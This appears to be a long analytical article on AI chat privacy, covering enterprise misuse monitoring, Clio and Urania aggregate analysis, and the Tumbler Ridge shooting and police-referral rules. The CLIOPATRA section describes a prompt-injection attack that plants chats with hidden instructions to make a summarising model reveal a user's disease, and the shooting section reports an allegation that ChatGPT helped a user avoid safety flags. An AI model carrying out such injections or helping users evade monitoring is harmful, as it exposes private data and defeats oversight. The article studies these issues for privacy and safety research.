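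Alerting the customer works badly when the customer is the attacker. A firm set up to commit fraud could ignore the alert, or use it to learn what to avoid. The provider then needs some information of its own. Knowing the type and severity of the suspected misuse might be enough to close an account, but probably not enough to tell the police what someone is planning.

Central storage has an advantage against attackers who use accounts at several companies, because the provider can search everyone's conversations together. If each customer keeps its own records, the provider can connect them only through whatever information leaves each customer's storage. Neither company's announcement explains how its system would do this.

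The temporary ZDR offer also complicates Anthropic's case. In August the company called retention "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks, yet from September, almost three months before the EFS beta, it let eligible customers use Fable without retention. It limited the offer to their internal business applications, kept its real-time classifiers running and reserved the right to withdraw the offer. Anthropic may well have judged that a known bank using Claude internally posed little danger. If so, the need for retention depends partly on how much a provider knows about its customers, and vetting them could sometimes reduce it.

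### How the two systems work

Under EFS, Claude's inputs and outputs go into the customer's cloud storage, where the customer sets the access rules and can encrypt the data with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Amazon and Google run the safeguards themselves for customers who use Claude through Bedrock or Google's managed service.

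When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can retrieve or feed into its existing alert system. Pogorelec reports that the case contains no prompts or responses, so the team presumably has to check its own records to see what happened. She also reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations, and that nobody uses them to train models or classifiers. Customers have to turn on customer-owned storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review separately, so an organisation that turns on only one does not get the full protection.

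PSP appears to store less. Convective, drawing on OpenAI's implementation guide, explains that the system saves an exchange if a safety classifier flags it or a sampling rule selects it. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location. If the customer has turned on its own keys, OpenAI cannot open the record with its key alone.

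OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, and use them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and investigates it. The customer can show OpenAI the conversation to appeal or to help with an investigation.

Saving only some exchanges is better for privacy, but it may weaken the detection PSP is meant to provide. If every step of an attack looks harmless, the classifier may refer none of them and the sample may include only a few. OpenAI could reduce this risk by having the classifier refer exchanges that are only slightly suspicious, but it would then store more innocent ones.

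In another version, called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the encrypted content on its own servers. OpenAI can impose this on a customer by giving written notice that a model is ineligible for ZDR. Its staff may not review the content unless the law requires it.

| | Anthropic's June rule | EFS | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Customer's cloud account | Customer's cloud account | OpenAI's servers |
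| Customer's own keys | Optional for eligible organisations | Optional | Yes, if turned on | Yes, by OpenAI's August account |
| What the provider's staff can see | Flagged conversations | No conversation content | Category and severity of alerts | Category and severity of alerts |
| Who investigates | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Customer's security team | Customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement | Customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement |
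| Exceptions and limits | Longer storage after a flag or under a legal duty | Customer must choose each protection | Suspected child abuse images; Safety Retention | Suspected child abuse images; review required by law |

Because a customer may be the attacker, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw a customer's zero data retention and read flagged content where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It calls this Safety Retention. OpenAI must first warn the customer in writing, which gives a dishonest customer time to stop or move elsewhere. But Safety Retention limits human reading to customers whom OpenAI has some reason to investigate.

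Both designs require customers to trust the provider's software. Encryption protects a stored conversation, but the monitoring system has to process it in readable form at some point, and the provider controls that system. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes combining confidential computing with remote attestation. Confidential computing runs software in a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot inspect, and remote attestation lets an outsider check what software is running there. Tetali lists software updates among the remaining challenges. An update could change what the software reports to the provider, so one inspection at the start would not be enough.

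The Next Web pointed out in August that outsiders could not yet check OpenAI's claim that nobody there reads the conversations. OpenAI now refers customers to a technical white paper, but that is the company's own description of its system, not an independent test.

Storing the conversations with the customer also means that new people may be able to read them. Convective warns businesses that they may now hold up to 30 days of encrypted AI conversations, which their own access rules must cover. An employee who has told the office chatbot about their depression might rather have a stranger at Anthropic find out than someone on their employer's security team. Under contextual integrity, the change of recipient matters even if the employer guards the record well. A court could also order the employer to hand over the record.

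### What the stored records have caught

The most relevant case is in Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026. According to Pogorelec's summary, attackers targeted roughly 50 organisations using an AI agent that delegated parts of the work to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. This supports the claim that some attacks span several sessions, so checking requests one at a time could easily miss the connection between them.

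The operation Pogorelec describes is much weaker evidence for a 30-day record. Pogorelec does not report how long it lasted, what first exposed it, or how far back investigators needed records. Anthropic's September announcement mentions "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse over the preceding months, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, but does not give the number of cases or their durations. OpenAI's announcement describes types of risk but no real case, and Houze's example was hypothetical.

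Neither Anthropic's explanation of the June rule nor its September announcement gives a reason for choosing 30 days over 7 or 90. To justify the figure, a company would need to know how long after the first relevant request it detected each confirmed case of misuse. If investigators could have caught nearly all of the cases with a week of records, the other three weeks would add little safety and a lot of privacy risk. If many attacks took months, 30 days would be too short. But a company that deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days will rarely discover slower attacks, so its records could make 30 days look like a better choice than it is.

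Exact figures might show attackers how slowly they need to work, which is a fair reason not to publish them. Anthropic and OpenAI could still give the figures to a regulator or an independent auditor.

### Why consumers did not get the same protections

Businesses won these changes because they could refuse to buy, and a teenager or patient using a free chatbot has no comparable influence. Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, and that it talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank classed as systemically important worldwide. The security chiefs of the largest American banks took part through an industry group. OpenAI's preview gave such customers an alternative, and The Next Web notes that The Wall Street Journal described it as an attempt to win customers unhappy with Anthropic.

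Consumers' terms did not change. Axios reports that PSP is for eligible enterprise and API customers and that OpenAI's ZDR controls do not apply to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic likewise designed EFS for organisations, so a person who uses Fable 5.2 in the Claude app remains under standard retention. In one respect, those terms protect privacy less than the June rule that many businesses disliked, because Anthropic automatically deletes a business customer's unflagged prompts after 30 days but keeps a consumer's chat until the user deletes it.

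The woman who asked about her sleeping tablets could therefore get different protection depending on which software she used. No Anthropic employee could read her question if a hospital offered her a service built on Claude and had turned on all of EFS, but an employee might read it if she typed the same words into the Claude app and a classifier flagged them.

A consumer has no cloud storage or security team, and no contract makes her responsible for how others use the model. Sending an alert to the person under suspicion would also achieve little. These are good reasons not to give consumers EFS in its present form, but they are weaker reasons against Private Retention, in which OpenAI stores the encrypted conversations itself. OpenAI could suspend a consumer's account after a severe alert and read the conversation only if the user shared it in an appeal.

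Under such a system, OpenAI would not read a flagged chat before suspending the user, so it would probably suspend more innocent people, some of whom might depend on the chatbot. It would also have little to tell the police about a user who was planning violence. Anthropic says EFS looks for signs such as stolen credentials and attempts to build cyber or biological weapons. Even if EFS detects these well, that would not show that software can judge whether a frightened or angry person is about to hurt someone.

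Anthropic and OpenAI now tell businesses that new systems can detect serious misuse without the AI companies' staff reading the conversations. This weakens the companies' case for reading consumers' chats to find the kinds of misuse those systems cover. A regulator applying the GDPR's necessity test could reasonably ask why the same software would not be enough for everyone else.

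## Clio: studying conversations without people reading them

A researcher studying whether a chatbot gives bad advice about medication needs to know what people ask and how it answers, but not who they are. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system for such research in which Claude reads the conversations and staff see only descriptions of large groups of them. Clio removes one reason for people to read chats, but it does not shorten the time a company keeps them.

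### How Clio groups conversations

Clio first extracts "facets", or features, from each conversation (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Ordinary code can count the messages, and a small Claude model answers questions such as what the user wants. For the woman who took a second dose of her sleeping tablets, the model might write that the user asked whether a double dose of a sleep medication was dangerous. Its instructions limit the answer to two sentences and forbid names, places and other identifying details.

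A second program converts each summary into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means clustering then uses these numbers to group the summaries. The woman's chat might be in a group with several hundred others about doses, even if the users worded them very differently.

A larger Claude model reads 50 random summaries from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a short description that fit only the first set. It is also told to leave out private information. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, so one person's chats cannot form a group alone. Another model then scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5 and removes any that still contain private details. A score of 3, the lowest that Anthropic accepts, means the text narrows the user down to a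 few thousand people.

### What Anthropic's own tests found

Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans between 17 and 24 October 2024. To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%, perhaps partly because Claude had been evasive when writing the test chats.

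The researchers also had people read 200 real conversations to check Clio's summaries, although Clio is meant to make it rarely necessary for staff to read users' chats. These reviewers judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged half of the conversations.

The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations. A Claude model judged that about 10% of the raw chats contained private information, as did about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The model had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. But Anthropic had made the examples with private information by adding fictional details, such as names and addresses, to clean descriptions. Those details are probably easier to spot than a combination of age, sex and unusual illness that could identify someone.

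### When staff can trace a group to accounts

Anthropic uses a version of Clio with fewer privacy protections to enforce its rules. This version omits the minimum group size and the final audit, and a small number of authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts. Anthropic tells users about this "different version" in the last paragraph of *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, after promising that employees have no access to raw conversations when they use Clio for research.

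Clio has caught misuse that checking conversations one at a time would miss. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic does not use Clio's groupings of conversations to take automatic action against users.

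The same analysis can pick out vulnerable users. To check its safety classifiers, Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. The instructions give "potential self-harm" as an example of a 4, which "likely needs review", and explicit threats of violence as an example of a 5. A conversation in which someone confides in Claude about self-harm would score almost as high as one in which someone threatens an attack. The paper does not report that staff opened chats because of these scores.

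Comparing the ratings with the classifiers' flags showed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged harmless requests for help with CVs, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. Fixing such errors is good for privacy because Anthropic can keep flagged chats for longer than others.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outside researchers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a 2026 pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. When a study reveals misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. That data doesn't identify accounts, but the team could presumably run the safety version on the same subject.

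### OpenAI's fixed categories

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, used automated classifiers to sort messages into predefined categories. Software first removed identifying details from the roughly 1.1 million conversations studied. The HBS AI Institute, with which one of the authors is associated, quotes the paper's statement that no member of the research team saw the content of users' messages. The researchers published only results covering at least 100 users.

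A fixed label cannot repeat a user's words, so this method can leak private details in fewer ways than Clio's written descriptions can. But it can count only the uses its designers listed, while Clio can reveal unexpected ones. The study also left out users under 18, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. This protected children's chats, but it also means the results cannot show whether ChatGPT treats children well.

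Neither study gives much reason to keep conversations for years. Clio's main sample covered eight days. OpenAI's covered more than a year, but a company could do a study that long by classifying each month's chats and then deleting them.

### An attack on a copy of Clio

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a copy of Clio and showed that an outsider could make it reveal a user's illness. They mixed an artificial medical chat with 1,000 real chats from a public dataset. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom.

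The copy published only groups of at least 50 chats, so the attacker planted 49. Each mentioned the known details, so that Clio would group it with the target's chat. Each also contained hidden instructions telling the first model to pass the text on unchanged and the second to name the disease in the group's description. If the target's chat went into another group, the planted group had only 49 members and Clio dropped it. The minimum group size was meant to protect the target, but it helped the attacker by ensuring that the planted group was published only if it contained someone else's chat.

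When the copy ran on Claude models, a simple text search of the output gave the right disease for 34 of 100 targets. An AI model guessing from the age, gender and symptom alone got 22 right. More worryingly, when the attacker answered only if a matching description appeared, it gave 17 answers and all were right. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from a copy running on Qwen, a different family of models.

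Across four model families, the attack produced 163 descriptions that revealed a disease, and the privacy auditor gave none of them a failing score. More than half received a perfect 5, with the explanation that they contained no names or places and that the symptoms were generic.

Using this attack against a chosen person would be much harder in practice. In a sample of 100,000 chats, it worked on only 2% of targets with the Claude models, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Anthropic also studies only a random sample of its traffic. If it sampled 1 chat in 100, the target's chat would have a 1% chance of inclusion, and the attacker would have to plant about 4,900 chats to expect 49 in the sample. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says such an attack is possible but would take effort far out of proportion to the reward,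 partly because the company reveals the sampling dates only after a study.

Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's details in advance. Anthropic's analysis covers dishonest researchers and people who plant chats separately, but not the possibility of them working together.

Anthropic also commissioned an audit from a privacy group at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users from the groups that the pilot was about to publish. They identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. The audit used real data and assumed an attacker who only reads what Anthropic publishes, while the CLIOPATRA attacker also tampers with Clio's input. Someone browsing the published groups is therefore unlikely to recognise a user, but Clio's safety against a determined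 attacker depends largely on the attack taking too much effort.

### Differential privacy and Google's Urania

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a Google system that offers a mathematical guarantee. Kairouz, who works at Google, is an author of both this paper and the attack on Clio. The guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can change the published results. Let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation, let M be the analysis, and let E be any set of possible results. M is differentially private if

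Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Pr stands for probability. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

Suppose a company counts the chats mentioning a rare disease and adds random noise to the total before publishing it, with ε set to 0.69 and δ to zero. Because e^0.69 is about 2, no result can be more than twice as likely with a given patient's chat as without it. If the true count is 12 with her chat and 11 without, the chance of publishing "12" is 1 in 3 with it and 1 in 6 without it. If a neighbour thought there was a 1% chance that her chat was in the data, seeing the published total could raise that estimate to at most about 2%.

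Urania adds noise when it forms the groups and counts their members. A model then takes a sample of chats from each group and picks up to five keywords per chat from a fixed list of about 200. Urania also adds noise to the keyword counts. A second model writes the group's description from the most common keywords, without seeing any chat. An instruction planted in a chat can therefore influence a few keywords but cannot make the second model copy someone's diagnosis.

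This protection makes the results much less informative. The table shows the total ε across all steps and how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's output.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Largest ratio allowed (e^ε) | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 17 | About 24 million | 72% |
| Low | 14 | About 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | About 3,000 | 27% |
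| High | 5 | About 150 | 8% |

Even the "high" privacy setting allows a ratio of 150, which is far weaker protection than in the rare disease example, and it loses more than nine topics in ten. The descriptions can also become vague. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, Urania put the chat under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". AI judges still preferred Urania's descriptions to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, which suggests that they favored tidy wording over detail.

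Noise can help in practice even when the formal guarantee is weak. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania running on Claude models with ε at 25, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right, compared with 100% against Clio. Liu and colleagues ran a milder test, which used the output to detect whether a set of 100 chats included a particular medical one. Their detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is chance. The gap is too small to show much about either system.

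The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so it weakens as a person has more of them. At an ε of 0.69, ten chats by the same patient could change the probability of a result by a factor of about 1,000, compared with 2 for a single chat. People with chronic illnesses, who may return to the same subject every week, would get the least protection. Google has nevertheless used Urania on real conversations, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), which studies requests to Google's image generator, Nano Banana.

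### What confidential computing adds

Clio and Urania limit what people learn from the results, but the company still holds the conversations and could read them. Confidential computing keeps even the machine's operator from inspecting the chats during processing. In remote attestation, the processor signs a digital fingerprint of the software, and the user's device can compare it with the expected fingerprint before sending anything. A match shows which program is running, but someone still has to read the code to check that it doesn't leak the chats.

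Sometimes information has to leave the protected area, for example when an AI agent searches the web or a safety system alerts the provider. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, propose a rule for these cases called "confine or declare". Before their system, CORDE, releases anything derived from a user's chat, it logs the exact content, the recipient and the stated reason. The log runs in its own protected area, and users receive an error if anyone has altered or deleted their records. In a test with AI agents that often called outside services, the logging made each task take 0.44% longer.

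If CORDE sent the provider an alert about the woman's tablets, she could later read exactly what it contained. That would give her a better record than the access log Christakis recommends, because she would not have to trust the provider to keep it honestly. But a user planning an attack could also read the alert about him. Being able to read an alert would not undo the disclosure. Shiina and colleagues also assume that the provider will not smuggle private details out in a hidden code.

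CORDE does not cover analyses that combine several users' data, so it could not by itself make Clio verifiable. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Google system that comes closer. It combines protected hardware with differential privacy, and outsiders can check, without Google's cooperation, that the company sees only aggregated results.

### People in danger and people with rare conditions

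Clio's totals can guide safety research, but they cannot identify one person in danger. If a thousand people ask about overdoses, Clio can show researchers what these users want to know, and a well-designed question can test whether Claude tells them to seek help. But Clio cannot show that one of them has already taken an overdose. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". To respond to an emergency, a company needs a system that examines individual chats, such as the automated monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI now offer businesses.

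Clio's totals can be misleading even when used only for research. Anthropic warns its partners against using group descriptions to measure how common a harm is, because Claude tends to describe minor problems in strong terms. Clio can also miss serious problems because it puts each conversation in only one group, and about 10% of Claude.ai chats cover several topics. If a teenager asks for help with an essay and then mentions being hit at home, Clio could group the conversation under homework.

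The minimum group size is a harder problem, because it protects people with rare conditions but can also hide harm to them. If a group contained only three patients who shared a disorder and had asked about divorce, an acquaintance might recognise one of them. But suppose a chatbot recommends fasting to people with a metabolic disorder that makes fasting dangerous. If 20 such chats appear in a sample of 250,000 and the minimum is 50, the system drops the group or merges it with others. Researchers might then see only a large group about dieting, in which most of the advice was harmless. After the Imperial College audit, Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which would hide more groups of this kind.

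Differential privacy has a similar effect, because the noise it adds hides small counts before large ones. Liu and colleagues could not determine which topics Urania had lost, so they could not rule out that these included topics raised by patients with rare diseases.

A larger sample would help without weakening anyone's protection. With 2.5 million chats, the 20 would become about 200, enough to pass the same minimum. That analysis would cost roughly $1,200 at the Clio paper's 2024 prices of about $49 per 100,000 conversations. A company could also have Claude first select every chat that mentions a rare disease, as Anthropic did with American politics before the 2024 election. Some conditions are so rare that even a company's full set of chats would include too few about them to reach the minimum. For those, researchers would probably have to ask patients to volunteer their conversations.

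## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the decision to tell the police

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June over conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. OpenAI's ordinary monitoring had identified her, and its staff had read what she wrote. Clio's totals could not have identified an individual user. The families of the dead argue that OpenAI should have told the police once its staff had read her conversations. But a rule broad enough to cover her could also send police to the homes of many people who would never have hurt anyone.

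### From the ban to the killings

OpenAI described the June decision most fully in a letter that Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer the case to the police because, based on what it could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

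Accounts differ on what the reviewers wanted. OpenAI confirmed soon after the shooting that staff had considered going to the police (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that some safety staff were in favour (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). The people suing OpenAI allege that two employees reviewed the account, judged the danger of serious violence to be credible and advised telling the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold.

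What the reviewers saw is also uncertain. The American magazine Mother Jones later reported that OpenAI banned the account over talk of attacking a famous shopping mall, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If that is right, the shooter had named a target, but not the school she attacked eight months later.

After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, writes of "various accounts" after the ban. Mark Follman, who wrote the Mother Jones report, asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, and Vennavally-Rao reports that the company declined to answer his questions.

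On the day of the attack, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School. The Republic reported that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the shooting.

OpenAI had the conversations and its staff had read them, so a longer retention period would not have changed the June decision. Storage could have helped with the second account, because a company can recognise a returning user only if it keeps something about the first account, such as an email address, phone number or device identifier. Any of these reveals much less than months of conversations. The stored chats have mattered most since the killings, as evidence of what OpenAI knew and how ChatGPT answered.

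### The lawsuits and the sealed chats

By November OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs are victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia. When the province sued in September, its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The RCMP told The Canadian Press that every company it had asked for information had complied. OpenAI therefore seems to have shared the chat history with the police but not with the province, which was about to sue it.

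Mother Jones published its report the same week, on 24 September. Follman said he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people who knew about the matter, whom the magazine did not name. He alleged that on the second account ChatGPT sometimes refused Van Rootselaar's requests, but also helped her avoid further flags and kept discussing mass killings. He also said she uploaded images of self-harm. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT was undermining the company's monitoring, and a classifier tuned to the wording used on the first account could easily have missed the conversations on the second.

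British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. In October, OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The dispute matters beyond this case because a privacy regulator is one of the few outsiders that can demand a company's internal records on flags and referrals without first winning a lawsuit.

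On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the California judge to dismiss all the cases. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations as it does books and video games. They also wanted the chat logs kept secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December and ordered their release on 8 December, apart from material on weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

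OpenAI had relied partly on privacy, citing British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose of their users' messages. Corley replied that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, and that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She did not decide whether it does, so users cannot be sure they have its protection.

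Corley wrote that the cases depend largely on how ChatGPT answered a user who said she was a minor and had mental health problems. The shooter was therefore also one of the vulnerable users whose privacy is at risk when companies keep chats. She is dead, and only the company, which her chats might embarrass, argued for keeping them private. The public has a strong interest in reading them, and Corley was probably right to release them. But the order shows that a conversation can become public once a company has stored it.

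### How OpenAI's referral rule changed

OpenAI announced its rule in *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, two months after the ban. A small team would review the conversations of users who appeared to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI might tell the police. It would not refer self-harm cases to them, because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many people were angry to learn that the company scanned chats and might pass them to the police.

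For the woman who asked about her sleeping tablets, the most important part of the rule is that it excludes self-harm. Even if OpenAI's systems classified her question as a sign of suicidal intent, OpenAI would give her a crisis line number and would not tell the police.

OpenAI soon made an exception for children. Its *Teen safety freedom and privacy*, from September 2025, says that if a user under 18 is having suicidal thoughts, the company will try to reach the user's parents. If it cannot reach them and harm is imminent, it will contact the authorities.

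By February 2026, O'Leary wrote, OpenAI had also made its criteria for referring threats against others to the police more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and regular checks of the thresholds at which automated systems flag violence.

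OpenAI's wording became firmer in April. The August post had said that OpenAI "may" refer an imminent threat, whereas OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It says that trained staff first review the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, and that a limited number of cases get a deeper investigation. It does not repeat the sentence about self-harm, but it mentions referral only for harm to others.

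OpenAI has kept the word "imminent" through every revision of its rule, but the word fits the Tumbler Ridge case badly because about eight months passed between the ban and the attack. A careful reviewer could have believed in June that Van Rootselaar was dangerous and still have doubted that she was about to act. If OpenAI would now refer the same account to the police without knowing when an attack might happen, it is using "imminent" to mean something closer to "serious". That may be a better standard, but users cannot tell from the published rule what the threshold is.

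In October OpenAI added measures that stop short of a referral. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). OpenAI also disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September, but not which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). By comparison, governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year (OpenAI, *Trust & transparency*).

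### Duties to warn in California, Europe and Canada

OpenAI wrote its own rule and can change it. Courts and legislatures have given others duties to warn, and the plaintiffs want the California court to extend one of those duties to OpenAI.

That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who finds, or should have found, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The state legislature later narrowed the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist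 can meet it by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

Mark Stacey, who lost his wife in the school shooting, argued in October that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is a good argument under the statute, but perhaps not under the reasoning in *Tarasoff*, where the court derived the duty from the relationship between therapist and patient before any statute existed. A court could ask whether a company has a similar relationship with its users if it invites them to confide in its product, reads what they write and bans some of them because of what it reads.

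Chatbot companies differ from therapists in important ways, however. A therapist has usually met the patient and knows some of their history, while OpenAI's reviewers see only text. *Tarasoff* doesn't require therapists to search the population for dangerous people, which is roughly what a company does when it scans every chat. The case also involved an identifiable victim, and visitors to a shopping mall are hard to describe that way. For patients, the duty is an exception to confidentiality, and the law still protects most of what they tell a therapist. Applying the duty to chatbots without that confidentiality would expose users to being reported without giving them the protection patients have.

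Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which are companies that store information at their users' request. A provider must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because suspicion is enough and the danger need not be imminent. If the two employees believed what the plaintiffs allege they did, that would probably have met the Article 18 threshold. It is less clear that a chatbot is a hosting service, because a saved chat history looks like stored user content but the service generates half of it.

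Canadian privacy law allows disclosure in such cases but does not require it. Under the federal law, PIPEDA, a business may disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but must then inform the person the information is about in writing without delay. A separate provision lets a business report a suspected crime to the authorities without informing that person. OpenAI could therefore have told the RCMP in June 2025 if it thought either provision applied. Sharma has called for mandatory rules and asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

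| Rule | Who it covers | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tarasoff*, as California later narrowed it | Psychotherapists | A patient's serious threat against an identifiable victim | Must protect the victim, for example by warning them and the police |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services in the EU | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Must inform the authorities |
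| PIPEDA | Businesses in Canada | An emergency, or a suspected crime | May disclose |
| OpenAI's rule of April 2026 | OpenAI, by its own choice | Imminent and credible risk to others | Notifies the police |

A duty to report only the threats a company is aware of can also discourage it from looking for them. A company that never reads its users' chats has little to report, and employing careful reviewers makes it liable for each threat they notice and misjudge. A legislature could avoid this by requiring some monitoring, but that would make scanning private conversations a legal obligation. Without that requirement, a company that monitors anyway can protect itself by reporting every doubtful case, and there could be very many.

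### How many harmless people a referral system would report

Planned violence is even rarer than ordinary misuse, so wrong flags are likely to outnumber correct ones by a wider margin. Suppose ChatGPT has 900 million users, which is consistent with the "hundreds of millions" in O'Leary's letter, and 900 of them are planning violence. That second figure and the rates that follow are assumed. A classifier flags 90% of those 900 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then keep 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones.

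| Stage | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share who are planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 900 | About 900 million | 1 in 1 million |
| After the classifier | 900 × 0.9 = 810 | 900 million × 0.001 = about 900,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| After human review | 810 × 0.9 = 729 | 900,000 × 0.01 = about 9,000 | About 1 in 13 |

Even though the reviewers in this example reject 99 of every 100 wrong flags, about twelve of every thirteen people they report to the police were planning nothing. To make even half of the referrals correct, they would have to let through only about 1 in every 1,200 wrong flags.

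They also dismiss 81 people who really are planning violence. The plaintiffs, however, allege that in June 2025 the reviewers recognised the danger and the company overruled them. If so, better classifiers and better-trained reviewers would not have helped.

OpenAI has promised to check its thresholds, but lowering them would involve a trade-off. Suppose a more sensitive classifier caught 95% of people planning violence but wrongly flagged 0.2% of other users. With the same reviewers, the police would hear about 40 more people who were planning violence and about 9,000 more who were not.

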